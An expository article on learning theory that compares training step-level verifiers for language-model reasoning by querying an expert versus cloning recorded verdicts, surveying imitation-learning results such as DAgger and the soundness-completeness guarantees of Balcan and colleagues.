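# Learning from Verifier Queries versus Learning from Expert Demonstrations

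## Reasoning traces, checkers and two ways to learn from an expert

Large language models solve many problems by writing out intermediate steps, and one early mistake can spoil every step after it. A common remedy is a learned verifier, a second model that judges each step as it appears. Training a verifier takes an expert who can tell right steps from wrong ones. The expert can judge cases that come up while the partly trained verifier is checking, or the learner can study recordings of the expert checking. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Verify to Amplify* that, for some checking problems, a learner that studies recordings of a perfect checker cannot get both of its error rates (accepting wrong steps and rejecting right ones) as low as a learner that asks the same checker questions, given the same number of practice problems. This is a result in learning theory, the mathematical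 study of how much data a learner needs.

### Steps, verdicts and errors

Balcan and colleagues give the example of a school problem, finding y ≥ 1 such that √(y − 1) = 4. Here is a solution in three steps.

1. Square both sides: (√(y − 1))² = 4².
2. Simplify: y − 1 = 16.
3. Add 1: y = 17.

A finite sequence of steps like this, written in answer to a problem, is a *reasoning trace*. Its first few steps are a *prefix*. The *generator* is the model that proposes the next step. The *verifier* is a function that takes the problem and a prefix and returns YES if the last step of the prefix follows validly from the problem and the earlier steps, and NO otherwise. To check a whole trace, one runs the verifier on each prefix in turn, and the first NO marks the first faulty step. Language model developers call learned verifiers of this kind process reward models. The *expert verifier*, such as a human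 mathematician, supplies the correct verdicts. The papers call it the oracle, and the main theorems assume that it never errs.

If a prefix already contains a fault, the definition allows the verifier to return anything. The basic definition also ignores progress, so "16 = 16" counts as a valid step even though it does not help reach y. The expert can, however, be someone who judges progress as well as validity, which matters when the aim is a finished solution. The steps do not have to be mathematical. Another of the paper's examples is a travel plan in which one step books a flight from Chicago to Sydney, and the verifier might check whether an action is safe or fits the user's wishes.

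Now suppose that after step 1 the generator writes y − 1 = 8, doubling the 4 instead of squaring it. A verifier that returns YES commits a *soundness error*: it accepts an incorrect step. Suppose instead that the generator writes y − 1 = 16 and the verifier returns NO. That is a *completeness error*, the rejection of a correct step. (Readers who go to *Verify to Amplify* will find a sentence in its introduction that defines both errors as rejecting a correct step. It is a slip, and the paper's formal definitions agree with the ones given here.)

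The two errors have different consequences. After the completeness error, the system requests another step 2, and the generator can propose y − 1 = 16 again. This takes an extra attempt or, if the verifier keeps rejecting the step, the system returns "I don't know". After the soundness error, y − 1 = 8 becomes part of the prefix. The next step, y = 9, follows correctly from it, and since the definition sets no requirements for a verifier once the prefix is faulty, there is no reason to expect a later verdict to catch the error. The user receives a wrong answer that the verifier has accepted, which is plainly worse than no answer in law or medicine, two of the fields that Balcan and colleagues mention.

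A wrong rejection does little harm by itself, but it can lead to a wrong acceptance. Many generators are *history-dependent*, meaning the next proposal may depend on all the earlier proposals and verdicts for the problem. A language model that keeps its rejected attempts in its context window is one example. After the verifier wrongly rejects y − 1 = 16, such a generator might keep the right-hand side and change the left, producing y² − 1 = 16. That step is wrong, and it may be unlike anything in the verifier's training data. If the verifier accepts it, a completeness error has led to a soundness error. The proof that recordings are insufficient depends on one error leading to the other in this way.

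### Two things called expert demonstrations

"Learning from expert demonstrations" can refer to two different kinds of data, and the difference decides what the theorem is about.

A *solution demonstration* is a correct reasoning trace written by an expert, such as the three steps above. A *verdict transcript* records a generator's proposals and the expert verifier's verdicts on them while the expert is in charge. For the same problem, after step 1, it might run: y − 1 = 8, NO; y − 1 = 16, YES; y = 17, YES. The demonstration shows how to solve the problem and contains no wrong steps, while the transcript shows how to check steps. The transcript includes wrong steps, but only those the generator happened to produce while receiving correct verdicts.

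The central theorem is about verdict transcripts, and the learner in the proof never sees a worked solution written by an expert. The paper describes the theorem as a limit on learning from "offline expert demonstrations", which a reader could easily take to mean worked solutions.

A related question is how much one can learn about checking solutions from correct examples alone. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025), written a year earlier by four of the same five authors, shows that the answer depends heavily on how complete the set of examples is. In one setting, the expert supplies every trace that the verifier should accept for each practice problem, and this list is short. The number of problems needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers, which for a million candidates is about 20 in base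 2. In another setting, many traces are correct, the expert supplies one of them at random, and the verifier must never accept a wrong trace. The number of problems needed can then grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

Worked solutions can also replace a live expert. Balcan and colleagues consider problems that have only a few correct traces, all of them on file. A program can then answer any question the learner would have asked the expert, returning YES if the prefix is the beginning of a stored trace and NO if it isn't. For example, it returns NO for step 1 followed by y − 1 = 8, because no stored solution begins that way. Although the data are stored in a file, the learning is still interactive because the program labels proposals that resulted from the learner's own verdicts. The method therefore does not contradict the theorem. However, it is demanding to require that the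 file contain every correct trace. Someone might skip a line and go from step 1 straight to y = 4² + 1, and if the file lacks that route, the program will label a correct step as wrong.

### What each learner sees

Each learner gets m practice problems, with the generator and the source of random problems held fixed. The generator carries nothing over from one problem to the next.

The learner from recordings uses *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning from recordings of an expert, with no further questions to the expert. It receives m verdict transcripts, in which the generator proposed steps and the expert's verdict decided whether each step joined the prefix or the generator had to try again. All the verdicts are correct, so the transcripts show only how the generator behaves when it receives correct verdicts. The learner uses them to produce one fixed verifier, which is then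 used with the generator without any more labels from the expert. The theorem allows the learner to use randomness and to output any function, including one outside the class of verifiers to which the expert belongs, so the result would still hold for a cleverer training method on the same recordings.

In *interactive learning*, the expert labels cases that result from the learner's own decisions. The learner starts with a provisional verifier. The generator proposes a step, the provisional verifier returns a verdict, and that verdict, right or wrong, enters the history on which the generator's next proposal depends. The expert labels the same proposals, but the generator never sees these labels, which are used only to correct the verifier. If the provisional verifier rejects y − 1 = 16, the session continues with the generator's next proposal, and the expert labels that too.

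Both learners thus receive equally accurate labels from the expert, and they differ only in which cases are labelled. Suppose that the generator produces y² − 1 = 16 only after someone has refused a correct step. The expert never refuses a correct step, so y² − 1 = 16 appears in none of the recordings, however many there are. More recordings still help indirectly, by making the verifier less likely to refuse a correct step. The interactive learner encounters y² − 1 = 16 as soon as its own mistake leads the generator to produce it, and the expert is there to label it. Such data are *on-policy*, meaning drawn from the situations that the learner's current behaviour produces. The imitation-learning algorithm DAgger is designed to collect such data.

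The verifier's performance in use matters most. For behaviour cloning, Balcan and colleagues define the soundness error rate as the probability that the finished verifier accepts an incorrect proposal while working with the generator, and the completeness error rate as the probability that it rejects a correct one. A verifier could agree with the expert on nearly every recorded case and still have high error rates in use, because its own rejections change which proposals it has to judge.

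### Measuring how hard a verifier is to learn

How much data a learner needs depends on the class of verifiers from which the expert might come. This class is usually written H, and |H| is the number of verifiers in it. For example, if a point in a solution has ten possible next steps and exactly one is wrong, H has ten verifiers, each rejecting a different step.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the expert's verdicts agree exactly with some function in the class. It holds here if the expert rejects one of the ten steps and accepts the other nine. If the expert rejects two, or later changes a verdict, no verifier in the class matches the expert's verdicts, so the theorems do not apply. Realizability is a strong assumption about human graders, and Balcan and colleagues list noisy feedback among their open problems.

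The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The class of all verifiers that reject exactly three of the ten steps has VC dimension 3. Any three steps can be marked YES or NO in eight ways, and some verifier in the class matches each of them, because the other seven steps leave room for the remaining rejections. No verifier in the class rejects four steps, so the class cannot label any four steps in every possible way. The class with a single rejection has VC dimension 1.

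The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs. For a finite class there is a short argument that uses |H| directly, and the 2025 paper applies it to verifiers. Call a candidate verifier bad if it errs on at least a fraction ε of traces. A bad candidate gets through m random labelled traces without a slip with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so to keep the chance that any of them survives below δ it is enough to take

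m = (1/ε)(log |H| + log(1/δ)).

With 1,024 candidates, an error of at most 1% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1,000 labelled traces. For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues proved a similar bound that replaces log |H| with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the longest trace length.

All of this assumes that new traces come from the same source as the training traces. As the 2025 paper points out, this assumption fails when a generator responds to a rejection by backing up and trying something else. Repeated attempts give a wrong trace many chances to be accepted, and the later attempts may not resemble the training data.

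A *mistake bound* needs no such assumption. It applies to an online learner, which judges a case, sees the correct label and moves on to the next. The bound is the largest number of errors the learner can make on any sequence of examples consistent with some verifier in the class, even if an adversary chooses the sequence. In the earlier example of ten steps with one wrong, a learner that accepts everything until corrected makes at most one error, a soundness error. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to refuse every step whose label it has not yet seen, so it can make nine completeness errors before only the wrong step remains. The total depends on which kind of error is tolerable, which is a good reason to count the two kinds separately. When both kinds are tolerable and the class is finite, the learner can take a majority vote among the verifiers that still fit the labels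 seen so far. Each error eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ |H| errors, or ten for 1,024 candidates.

Such results are usually written in notation that drops constants. O(1/m) means at most some constant times 1/m, and Ω(1/m) means at least some constant times 1/m. A tilde, as in Õ(1/m), also hides logarithmic factors, so (log m)/m counts as Õ(1/m). Usage varies, and the summary table in the 2025 paper uses the tilde to hide every quantity except |H| and the VC dimension. Balcan and colleagues construct a checking problem on which interactive learning achieves a soundness error of Õ(1/m) and a completeness error of Õ(d/m), where d is the VC dimension. On the same problem, behaviour cloning from m recordings must have either a completeness error above a fixed constant or a soundness error of Ω(d/m).

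## When querying an expert helps in ordinary imitation learning

The case for querying a live expert is older than learned verifiers and comes from imitation learning, in which a learner tries to act as an expert would, for example when steering a car or playing a video game. At each moment the learner is in some *state*, such as a position on the road, and picks an *action*, which affects the next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The number of decisions in one run is the *horizon*, written H (unrelated to the class of verifiers, which is also written H). A verifier also fits this description. Its state is the problem and everything that has happened on it so far, including the latest proposal, and its action is YES or NO.

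### Compounding error

Suppose a learner learns to steer by copying recordings of a driver. In road positions the driver visited, it nearly always steers as the driver did. Then it turns slightly too late and ends up near the verge. The driver never went there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess takes the car further from the recorded positions, where the next guess is no better. This is called *compounding error*, in which one mistake in a familiar state leads to a string of mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

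*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon H. To see why, suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the clone disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits, averaged over the H steps. The rates at the individual steps, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then add up to Hε.

1. Until the first disagreement, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step h is therefore at most ε_h.
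2. After that, the recordings give no assurance about the clone. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most H in total.
3. Summing over all steps, the clone's expected extra cost compared with the expert is at most H × (ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H × Hε = H²ε.

With 100 decisions per run and an error rate of 0.1%, one would expect 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes did not affect later decisions. The bound allows an extra cost of 10, and some problems reach it. For example, suppose the clone errs only on the first decision, which it gets wrong in 10% of runs. If each of those runs incurs the maximum cost of 100 and the expert's cost is always zero, the average extra cost is 10.

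Errors can compound even when mistakes are reversible. Suppose a learner has to continue a row of identical bits by repeating the previous one, but flips the bit by mistake with probability ε. After a flip, it repeats the wrong bit until a second mistake corrects it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of wrong outputs in a task of this kind. For 100 steps and ε = 0.1%, the formula gives about 4.7, which is 47 times the naive estimate of 0.1.

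### DAgger

The trouble comes from states that nobody has labelled, so the obvious remedy is to let the learner reach those states and have the expert label them. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this in rounds. Ross and colleagues give the algorithm as follows, where π* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the learner's.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step the expert takes control with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner does.
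3. Run πᵢ for H steps, as many times as the budget allows.
4. For every state visited, record the action that the expert would have taken there, whoever was in control.
5. Add these pairs of states and actions to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return whichever π̂ᵢ does best on validation runs.

In the simplest version, which often worked best in practice, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The first round is plain behaviour cloning, and in every later round the learner chooses the actions while the expert only supplies labels. Interactive verifier training has the same form as these later rounds.

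The guarantee has two parts. The first applies to any policy that errs at rate ε in the states it visits *itself*. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Consider a series of runs, starting with one in which the policy makes all H decisions. In the next run the expert makes the last decision, then the last two, and so on until the expert makes them all. Each run replaces one more of the policy's decisions with the expert's, and the expert makes every decision after it. The replacement changes the cost only if the two decisions differ, and then by at most u. Over all H replacements, the policy's extra cost relative to the expert is therefore at most uHε.

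If a driver can steer back from the verge within two or three steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to H. If the road runs along a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the bound is H²ε again. By this argument, interaction helps only where the expert could have recovered from the learner's mistake.

The second part shows that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate in its own states. Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best in every round to date. For suitable loss functions (strongly convex ones), a learner that always does this has an average loss close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Each round's loss is measured in the states of that round's policy, so at least one of the policies must do about as well as the average in its own states. Ross and colleagues conclude that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional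 to uH, some policy has a total cost of at most

J(π*) + uHε_N + O(1),

where J(π*) is the expert's cost and ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class could have achieved on the states visited. This version assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the guarantee needs a number of rounds proportional to u²H².

DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert. But the bounds take the error rates ε and ε_N as given. They don't specify how many recordings or sessions with an expert are needed to reach those rates, so we can't use them to determine which kind of data is worth more.

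### How many runs each learner needs

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, answered that question for problems with a finite list of states. Their bounds use these quantities:

- |S| is the number of states, and |A| is the number of actions available in each.
- H is the horizon. Each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a run earns at most H.
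- N is the number of runs. The offline learner gets N recordings of the expert, and the interactive learner gets N runs of its own during which it can ask for the expert's action in the current state.
- μ measures recoverability. A problem is *μ-recoverable* if one wrong action, followed by the expert's correct play, lowers the expected reward by at most μ. It plays the part that u played for costs.

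The *suboptimality* of a policy is the expert's expected reward minus the policy's. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that an interactive learner can achieve suboptimality of order μ|S|H/N, and that no interactive learner can do better in general, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that, with at least three states and at least H actions, for any offline learner there is a recoverable problem, with μ as low as 1, on which its suboptimality is at least of order |S|H²/N (or of order H, if that is smaller).

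Suppose a problem has 50 states, 100 decisions per run and μ = 2, and each learner gets 10,000 runs. The interactive learner loses about 2 × 50 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 point out of a possible 100. The offline learner loses about 50 × 100² / 10,000 = 50 points on the worst problem, and would need 500,000 runs to reduce that to 1 point. The formulas leave out constants, so only the ratio between the two losses, H/μ = 50, is at all reliable.

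The construction behind the lower bound explains the difference. It includes a bad state that gives no reward. The expert never enters this state, and only one action leads out of it. Expert demonstrations therefore never show an offline learner how to leave. If the learner enters the bad state, it has at least H actions to choose from and a fair chance of staying there for the rest of the run. An interactive learner enters the bad state during training and asks the expert, who tells it which action leads out.

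Querying the expert helps only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If no action leads out of the bad state, the expert's advice there is useless. Earlier work had shown that without recoverability, even a learner free to query can do no better than order |S|H²/N in the worst case, a rate behaviour cloning already achieves.

### Behaviour cloning catches up

A finite list of states is a poor model of a neural network. In the setting just described, the expert may follow a different rule at each of the 100 steps, and its choice in one state gives no information about its choice in another. A neural network usually applies the same weights at every step. When the expert follows a linear rule over d features, Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for cloning grows like dH²/N if each step has its own rule, but only like dH/N if all the steps share one, because each recording then supplies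 H examples of the shared rule.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) took this much further. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate their theorem for a deterministic expert. Behaviour cloning from N recordings has, with high probability, suboptimality of order

R log B / N,

up to logarithmic factors. Here B is the number of policies in the learner's class, and R is the most that a whole run can earn. The horizon does not appear at all. The theorem is for cloning with *log loss*, which scores a policy by adding up log(1/p) over the recorded actions, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the expert took.

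Three conditions make this possible. The policy class must contain the expert's exact policy (realizability). The policies must share their parameters across steps, since otherwise log B grows with H. And the total reward must stay within a fixed range R however long the run is, as when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If every step can earn a full point, R equals H, which reintroduces one factor of the horizon.

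When policies are deterministic, a policy that gives zero probability to a recorded action has infinite log loss, so the learner must pick one that matches every recorded action. By the earlier count of surviving candidates, a policy that matches all N recordings very likely departs from the expert in no more than about log B / N of the expert's runs. The learner loses at most R on a run with a departure and nothing on any other run, because there it does exactly what the expert would have done. Its expected loss is therefore at most about R log B / N.

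With a million candidates, log B is about 14. If the total reward for a run is at most 1, then 1,400 expert demonstrations reduce the loss to about 0.01, regardless of how many decisions a run has.

This is consistent with the earlier bounds. The H²ε bound is correct for a given error rate per decision. When the steps share parameters, longer recordings contain more labelled decisions, so the error rate per decision falls as H rises, which cancels one factor of H. Fixing the total reward removes the other. The theorem also reproduces the rate for finite lists of states. A separate table for each step allows |A|^(|S|H) policies, so log B is |S|H log |A|, and with R = H the loss is of order |S|H² log |A| / N.

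This undercut the usual case for interaction, which rested on the difference between H² and H, because behaviour cloning has no quadratic penalty under Foster, Block and Misra's conditions. They also proved that no interactive method can improve on cloning in general if one counts whole annotated runs. There are exceptions, such as the recoverable problems of Rajaraman and colleagues, but the horizon alone was no longer a reason to pay for an expert's time.

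Of the three conditions, realizability is the least plausible in practice. A small model distilled from a large one probably cannot reproduce everything the large one does, and a robot with a narrow camera cannot copy a human who sees the whole room. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot represent their expert, a setting where quadratically compounding errors are again a problem for behaviour cloning.

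### Paying per answer instead of per run

Li and Zhang also assume realizability, but they compare learners by the number of states the expert labels instead of the number of runs. Counting runs treats each run as H expert answers, even if an interactive learner needed only one.

Stagger is a version of DAgger that queries the expert once per round. The learner runs its current policy, picks one state at random from the run, queries the expert for the action it would take there, and updates the policy. After n queries, the learner's suboptimality is of order μH log B / n, where μ is again the recovery cost.

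A live answer usually takes more effort than a recorded action, because the expert has to assess an unfamiliar situation. Suppose it takes C times as much. The effort spent on n live answers could then produce Cn recorded actions, or Cn/H complete recordings. With that many recordings, the cloning bound gives a suboptimality of order RH log B / (Cn). Stagger has the better guarantee when C is much smaller than R/μ.

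For example, suppose each run has 1,000 decisions and earns up to 1,000 points, any mistake can be corrected with a loss of at most 10 points, and live answers cost three times as much as recorded ones. With log B = 14, Stagger's bound after 14,000 live answers is about 10 points. The same money buys recordings of 42 full runs, for which the cloning bound is about 333 points. The two bounds would be equal if a live answer cost 100 times as much as a recorded one.

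Li and Zhang also tested the idea on four simulated robot tasks with 1,000 decisions per run. When each queried label counted the same as a demonstrated one, Stagger did better than cloning and was more stable, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Four simulations are limited evidence, and the experts were trained networks that answer instantly, so Li and Zhang chose C rather than measuring the effort a query takes from a person. Their way of counting labels still seems right for verifiers, because checking one doubtful step is different work for a mathematician from giving verdicts on a whole solution.

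### Noisy experts and small models

Interaction has a much larger advantage when the expert makes mistakes. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a noisy expert, learning from recordings alone can require exponentially many samples in H, while an interactive learner avoids this. The learner in this setting aims to match what the expert would do without the noise.

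A toy case shows how such a gap can arise. A path has 50 forks, and one wrong turn ends the chance of any reward. The expert takes the wrong turn a quarter of the time at each fork. Fewer than one recording in a million reaches the last fork on the right path, so a learner with a few thousand recordings has no data about the later forks. An interactive learner can ask the expert about the first fork several times to find the right turn, take it, and then do the same at the next fork. The number of questions then grows roughly in proportion to the number of forks.

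RAVIOLI, an interactive algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues, also queries the expert selectively. It does so only when its top predictions of the expert's action are too close to separate, given its remaining uncertainty about the expert. On CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it performed as well as methods that query at every step while making far fewer queries.

However, this result cannot explain the separation for verifiers. Sekhari and colleagues note that no such strong separation holds when the expert is noise-free, and the main theorems of Balcan and colleagues assume an expert that never makes mistakes.

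Another answer depends on what the learner has to be able to represent. DAgger and behaviour cloning both try to copy the expert's actions. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, consider learners that instead model the expert's *value function*, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action in a given state and then letting the expert continue. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, an expert might use a complicated rule based on the weather to choose between two equally good routes. A learner that copies the expert has to represent that rule, but both routes have the same value, so the learner can ignore the weather if only the reward matters.

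Their algorithm, OVI, learns the decisions in order from the first to the last. For step h, it works as follows.

1. Use the policies already learned for the earlier steps to reach a collection of states, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. From the class of candidate value functions, pick the one that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's current ones.
3. Shift the learner's policy towards the actions that this function rates highly.
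4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, average the resulting policies, and go on to step h + 1.

If the candidate class contains the expert's value function, OVI comes within any chosen distance ε of the expert's reward. The number of queries this takes depends on the logarithm of the size of that class, and not on the size of the policy class. But it also grows steeply with other quantities, with factors including H⁵ and 1/ε⁴ in the basic version. Viano and colleagues leave open whether value-based methods can avoid the extra dependence on the horizon.

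No offline method can match this. Viano and colleagues constructed a family of problems with only two decisions per run and two candidate value functions, one of which is always correct. Any offline learner still needs on the order of X/ε recordings on some problem in the family, where X is proportional to the number of states. With a million states and ε = 0.1, that is about ten million recordings. OVI solves the same problems with a single query at a state that the expert's runs never reach.

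Whether learning is feasible with a moderate amount of data therefore depends on what the learner can represent. If it can represent the expert's policy, either recordings or queries suffice. If it can represent the expert's value function but not the policy, queries suffice but recordings in general do not. If it can represent only the reward function, neither suffices in general, because the learner can know which states give reward without knowing which actions lead to them.

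Viano and colleagues tested this on four standard control tasks, with an expert network 64 units wide and learners between 2 and 64 units wide. At full width, cloning and DAgger both did well. As the learner shrank, both got worse, while OVI stayed ahead at every size. DAgger's decline means that interaction alone was not enough when the learner was too small to copy the expert. The evidence is indirect, because a narrow network is only a stand-in for a class that lacks the expert's policy, and the experiments used a simplified version of OVI.

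### One total for two kinds of error

Balcan and colleagues proved that interactive learning can achieve something that behaviour cloning cannot, even though the verifier problem appears to satisfy every condition under which cloning should do well. The expert never errs, belongs to the learner's class, and applies the same function at every step. If the loss on each practice problem is 1 when the verifier gives any wrong verdict and 0 otherwise, the total stays in a fixed range and the survival argument applies directly. A verifier that fits m transcripts then has a total error of order d/m, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension.

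Both results are correct, because reward and cost add all errors into a single number. For example, if d = 100 and m = 10,000, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the interactive learner accepts wrong steps at a rate of about 0.0001 and rejects right ones at a rate of about 0.01 on the problem that Balcan and colleagues constructed, for a total of about 0.0101. A cloned verifier might make each kind of error at a rate of 0.01, for a total of 0.02. The totals differ by about a factor of two, which bounds of this kind ignore, but the rates of accepting wrong steps differ by a factor of a hundred.

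Penalizing wrong acceptances more heavily would separate the totals, but the general bounds would still not reflect the difference. The larger penalty determines both R, the range of the total, and μ, the largest penalty for a single mistake, so the cloning bound and the interactive bound would rise by the same factor. Finding the difference requires counting the two kinds of error separately from the start.

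## Using the learned verifier to make a weak generator reliable

A mistake bound can count the two kinds of error separately. Write M_s for the most soundness errors that an online learner can make, and M_c for the most completeness errors, on any sequence of cases that fits some verifier in the class. In the earlier example of ten steps with one wrong, the learner that accepts everything until corrected has M_s = 1 and M_c = 0, while the learner that never accepts a wrong step has M_s = 0 and M_c = 9. For a given limit on soundness errors, Balcan and colleagues call the smallest total that a deterministic learner can guarantee the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension of the class. A user would rather know how often the generator and verifier together will return a wrong answer or no answer. Balcan and colleagues derive both rates from M_s and M_c. Their main assumption is that the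 generator has some chance of getting each step right.

### A modest chance at every step

A generator is *α-good* on a problem if, after every correct prefix it can produce, its next step is correct with probability at least α. If α = 0.3 and solutions have 20 steps, such a generator on its own may complete a correct solution with probability as low as 0.3²⁰, about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or once in 29 billion attempts.

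With a perfect verifier, the generator can retry one step instead of the whole solution. Each proposal is wrong with probability at most 0.7, so 20 proposals in a row are all wrong with probability at most 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Over 20 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is at most 1.6%, so the generator succeeds at least 98% of the time. It needs about 67 proposals on average to finish.

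The limit of 20 tries comes from bounding the chance that every try at a step fails. For r tries, this chance is at most (1 − α)^r, which is at most e^(−αr). Setting r = (1/α) ln(L/δ) lowers the bound to δ/L, where L is the number of steps and δ is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. Adding this bound over all L steps gives a total chance of failure of at most δ. With δ = 0.05, r is ln(400)/0.3 = 19.97, which rounds up to 20. The actual chance of getting stuck is well below 5% because e^(−αr) overstates the chance that every try fails.

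A learned verifier has to be very accurate for this to work. In the example, the generator makes about 47 wrong proposals before completing a solution, and the verifier could make a soundness error on any of them. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct step and rejects each wrong one with probability 99%, independently. An accepted step is then correct with probability 0.3/0.307, or 97.7%, and all 20 accepted steps are correct only 63% of the time. For this reason, Balcan and colleagues measure errors per problem rather than per verdict.

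α-goodness is also a condition on the expert. It implies that every correct prefix the generator produces can lead to a complete correct trace. For that trace to be a solution, the expert has to judge progress as well as validity.

Few generators are α-good on every problem. Balcan and colleagues call a generator *(α, γ)-good* if it is α-good on at least a fraction γ of the problems it will face, weighted by how often they come up. They also allow a set of N generators, which is α-good if at every step at least one member, not necessarily the same one each time, has probability α or more of proposing a correct continuation. If a problem needs some calculus, then a proof by induction, then a geometric argument, a set with one specialist in each could solve it even if no single member could. The number of tries per step becomes (1/α) ln(NL/δ), rounded up, and every member makes a proposal on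 each try. In the example, three generators would get 24 tries per step and could make up to 1,440 proposals on one problem, compared with 400 for a single generator.

For a history-dependent generator, the condition has to hold only after histories in which every verdict agreed with the expert's. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a generator that proposes correct steps half the time until the verifier rejects a correct one, then proposes only wrong steps, and still counts as ½-good.

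This is enough for the guarantee. If the verifier makes no errors on a problem, the history stays in agreement with the expert, and the generator keeps its probability α at every step. If the verifier makes an error, the analysis already counts that problem as a possible failure, so it doesn't matter how badly the generator performs afterwards.

### Training on the verifier's own sessions

Training begins with a batch of random practice problems. Each problem gives one session, which runs as follows.

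1. The session starts with an empty prefix and an empty history.
2. Each generator proposes a next step. The current verifier returns YES or NO on each proposal, and the proposals and verdicts join the history. The expert labels the proposals too, for the learner's use only.
3. If the verifier rejects every proposal, the generators try again until they run out of rounds for that step.
4. If the verifier accepts a proposal, that step joins the prefix and the session moves on. If it accepts several at once, the one from the lowest-numbered generator joins.
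5. If the rounds run out, the session ends. The learner looks for the first verdict that disagreed with the expert's and updates the verifier on it. If every verdict was right, the verifier stays as it is.
6. If the prefix reaches L steps, the expert's labels show whether all of them are correct. If one is wrong, the learner updates the verifier on the first faulty step, which counts as a soundness error.

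A training session continues after the verifier rejects a correct step. In the earlier example, the verifier refuses y − 1 = 16 and then accepts y² − 1 = 16. If the session stopped at the refusal, the learner would record a completeness error and never see the wrong answer that followed. Such wrong answers would count towards M_c, which may be large, so their number would be bounded only by M_s + M_c. Because the session continues, the learner records the wrong answer as a soundness error, and it can make at most M_s of those. It can ignore the earlier refusal because the mistake bounds hold for any sequence of cases that agrees with the expert's labels, including one that omits the refusal.

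A refusal can also turn out to be harmless. The generator might respond with y = 4² + 1, which is another correct route, and finish the solution. The session then ends with a correct trace, and the procedure records no error. (The error rates that Balcan and colleagues define for behaviour cloning use a stricter count, in which every refusal of a correct step is a completeness error.)

The learner keeps every version of the verifier from training, then draws a second batch of problems to choose among them. Each version works through each problem with the generators, without any updates. If a version returns a complete trace, the expert checks the trace's L steps. If it gives up, the expert checks all its verdicts, and the first wrong one determines the session's error type. The learner picks a version with both error rates comfortably below their targets in this test. If there is none, the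 procedure halts and reports failure.

In deployment, the chosen verifier runs the same kind of session without the expert. The system returns the trace if the verifier accepts L steps, and returns "I don't know" if the rounds run out at any step.

### The guarantee

Write M for M_s + M_c, and let ε be the total error rate that the user will accept. The theorem divides ε in proportion to the two mistake bounds:

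ε_s = ε M_s / M  and  ε_c = ε M_c / M.

Suppose that the generators are (α, γ)-good and that the expert's verdicts agree with some verifier in the class. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a system with these properties:

- It returns an incorrect trace on at most a fraction ε_s of problems.
- It returns "I don't know" on at most a fraction (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ of problems.

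The number of practice problems, counting both batches, is

O( M/ε + (1/ε) · M/(min(M_s, M_c) + 1) · log(M/δ) ),

and the number of questions to the expert is

O( (M/ε) · M/(min(M_s, M_c) + 1) · log(M/δ) · (LN/α) · log(LN/δ) ).

Each term in the bound on the probability of answering "I don't know" corresponds to one way of failing to answer. The generators may not be α-good on the problem (1 − γ). The verifier may reject a correct step (ε_c) or accept a wrong step that leaves no correct way to continue (ε_s). The generators may also run out of tries through bad luck on this problem (δ). The symbol δ also denotes the probability that training fails.

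Suppose the learner makes at most 1 soundness error and at most 99 completeness errors, and set ε = 0.1. Then ε_s is 0.1% and ε_c is 9.9%. If the generator from the example is 0.3-good on 95% of problems, the system outputs "I don't know" on at most 5 + 9.9 + 0.1 + 5 = 20% of problems, returns a wrong answer on at most 0.1%, and solves at least 79.9%.

The leading term in the number of problems, M/ε, equals both M_s/ε_s and M_c/ε_c. Ignoring logarithms, the rate of wrong answers after m practice problems is therefore about M_s/m, and the completeness error rate is about M_c/m. If the learner never makes a soundness error, the system never returns a wrong answer, but for some classes M_c is then enormous.

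In general, no learner can make the combined rate of wrong answers and abstentions much lower. Balcan and colleagues show this with n problems so rare that m practice problems include only about n/8 of them on average. Each contains one doubtful step that may be right or wrong, and the verifier has to guess on the problems missing from practice. If it accepts a doubtful step that is wrong, the user gets a wrong answer, and if it rejects one that is right, the generator proposes only wrong steps from then on. The combined rate must therefore be of order n/m, though a learner can still choose how much of it comes from wrong answers.

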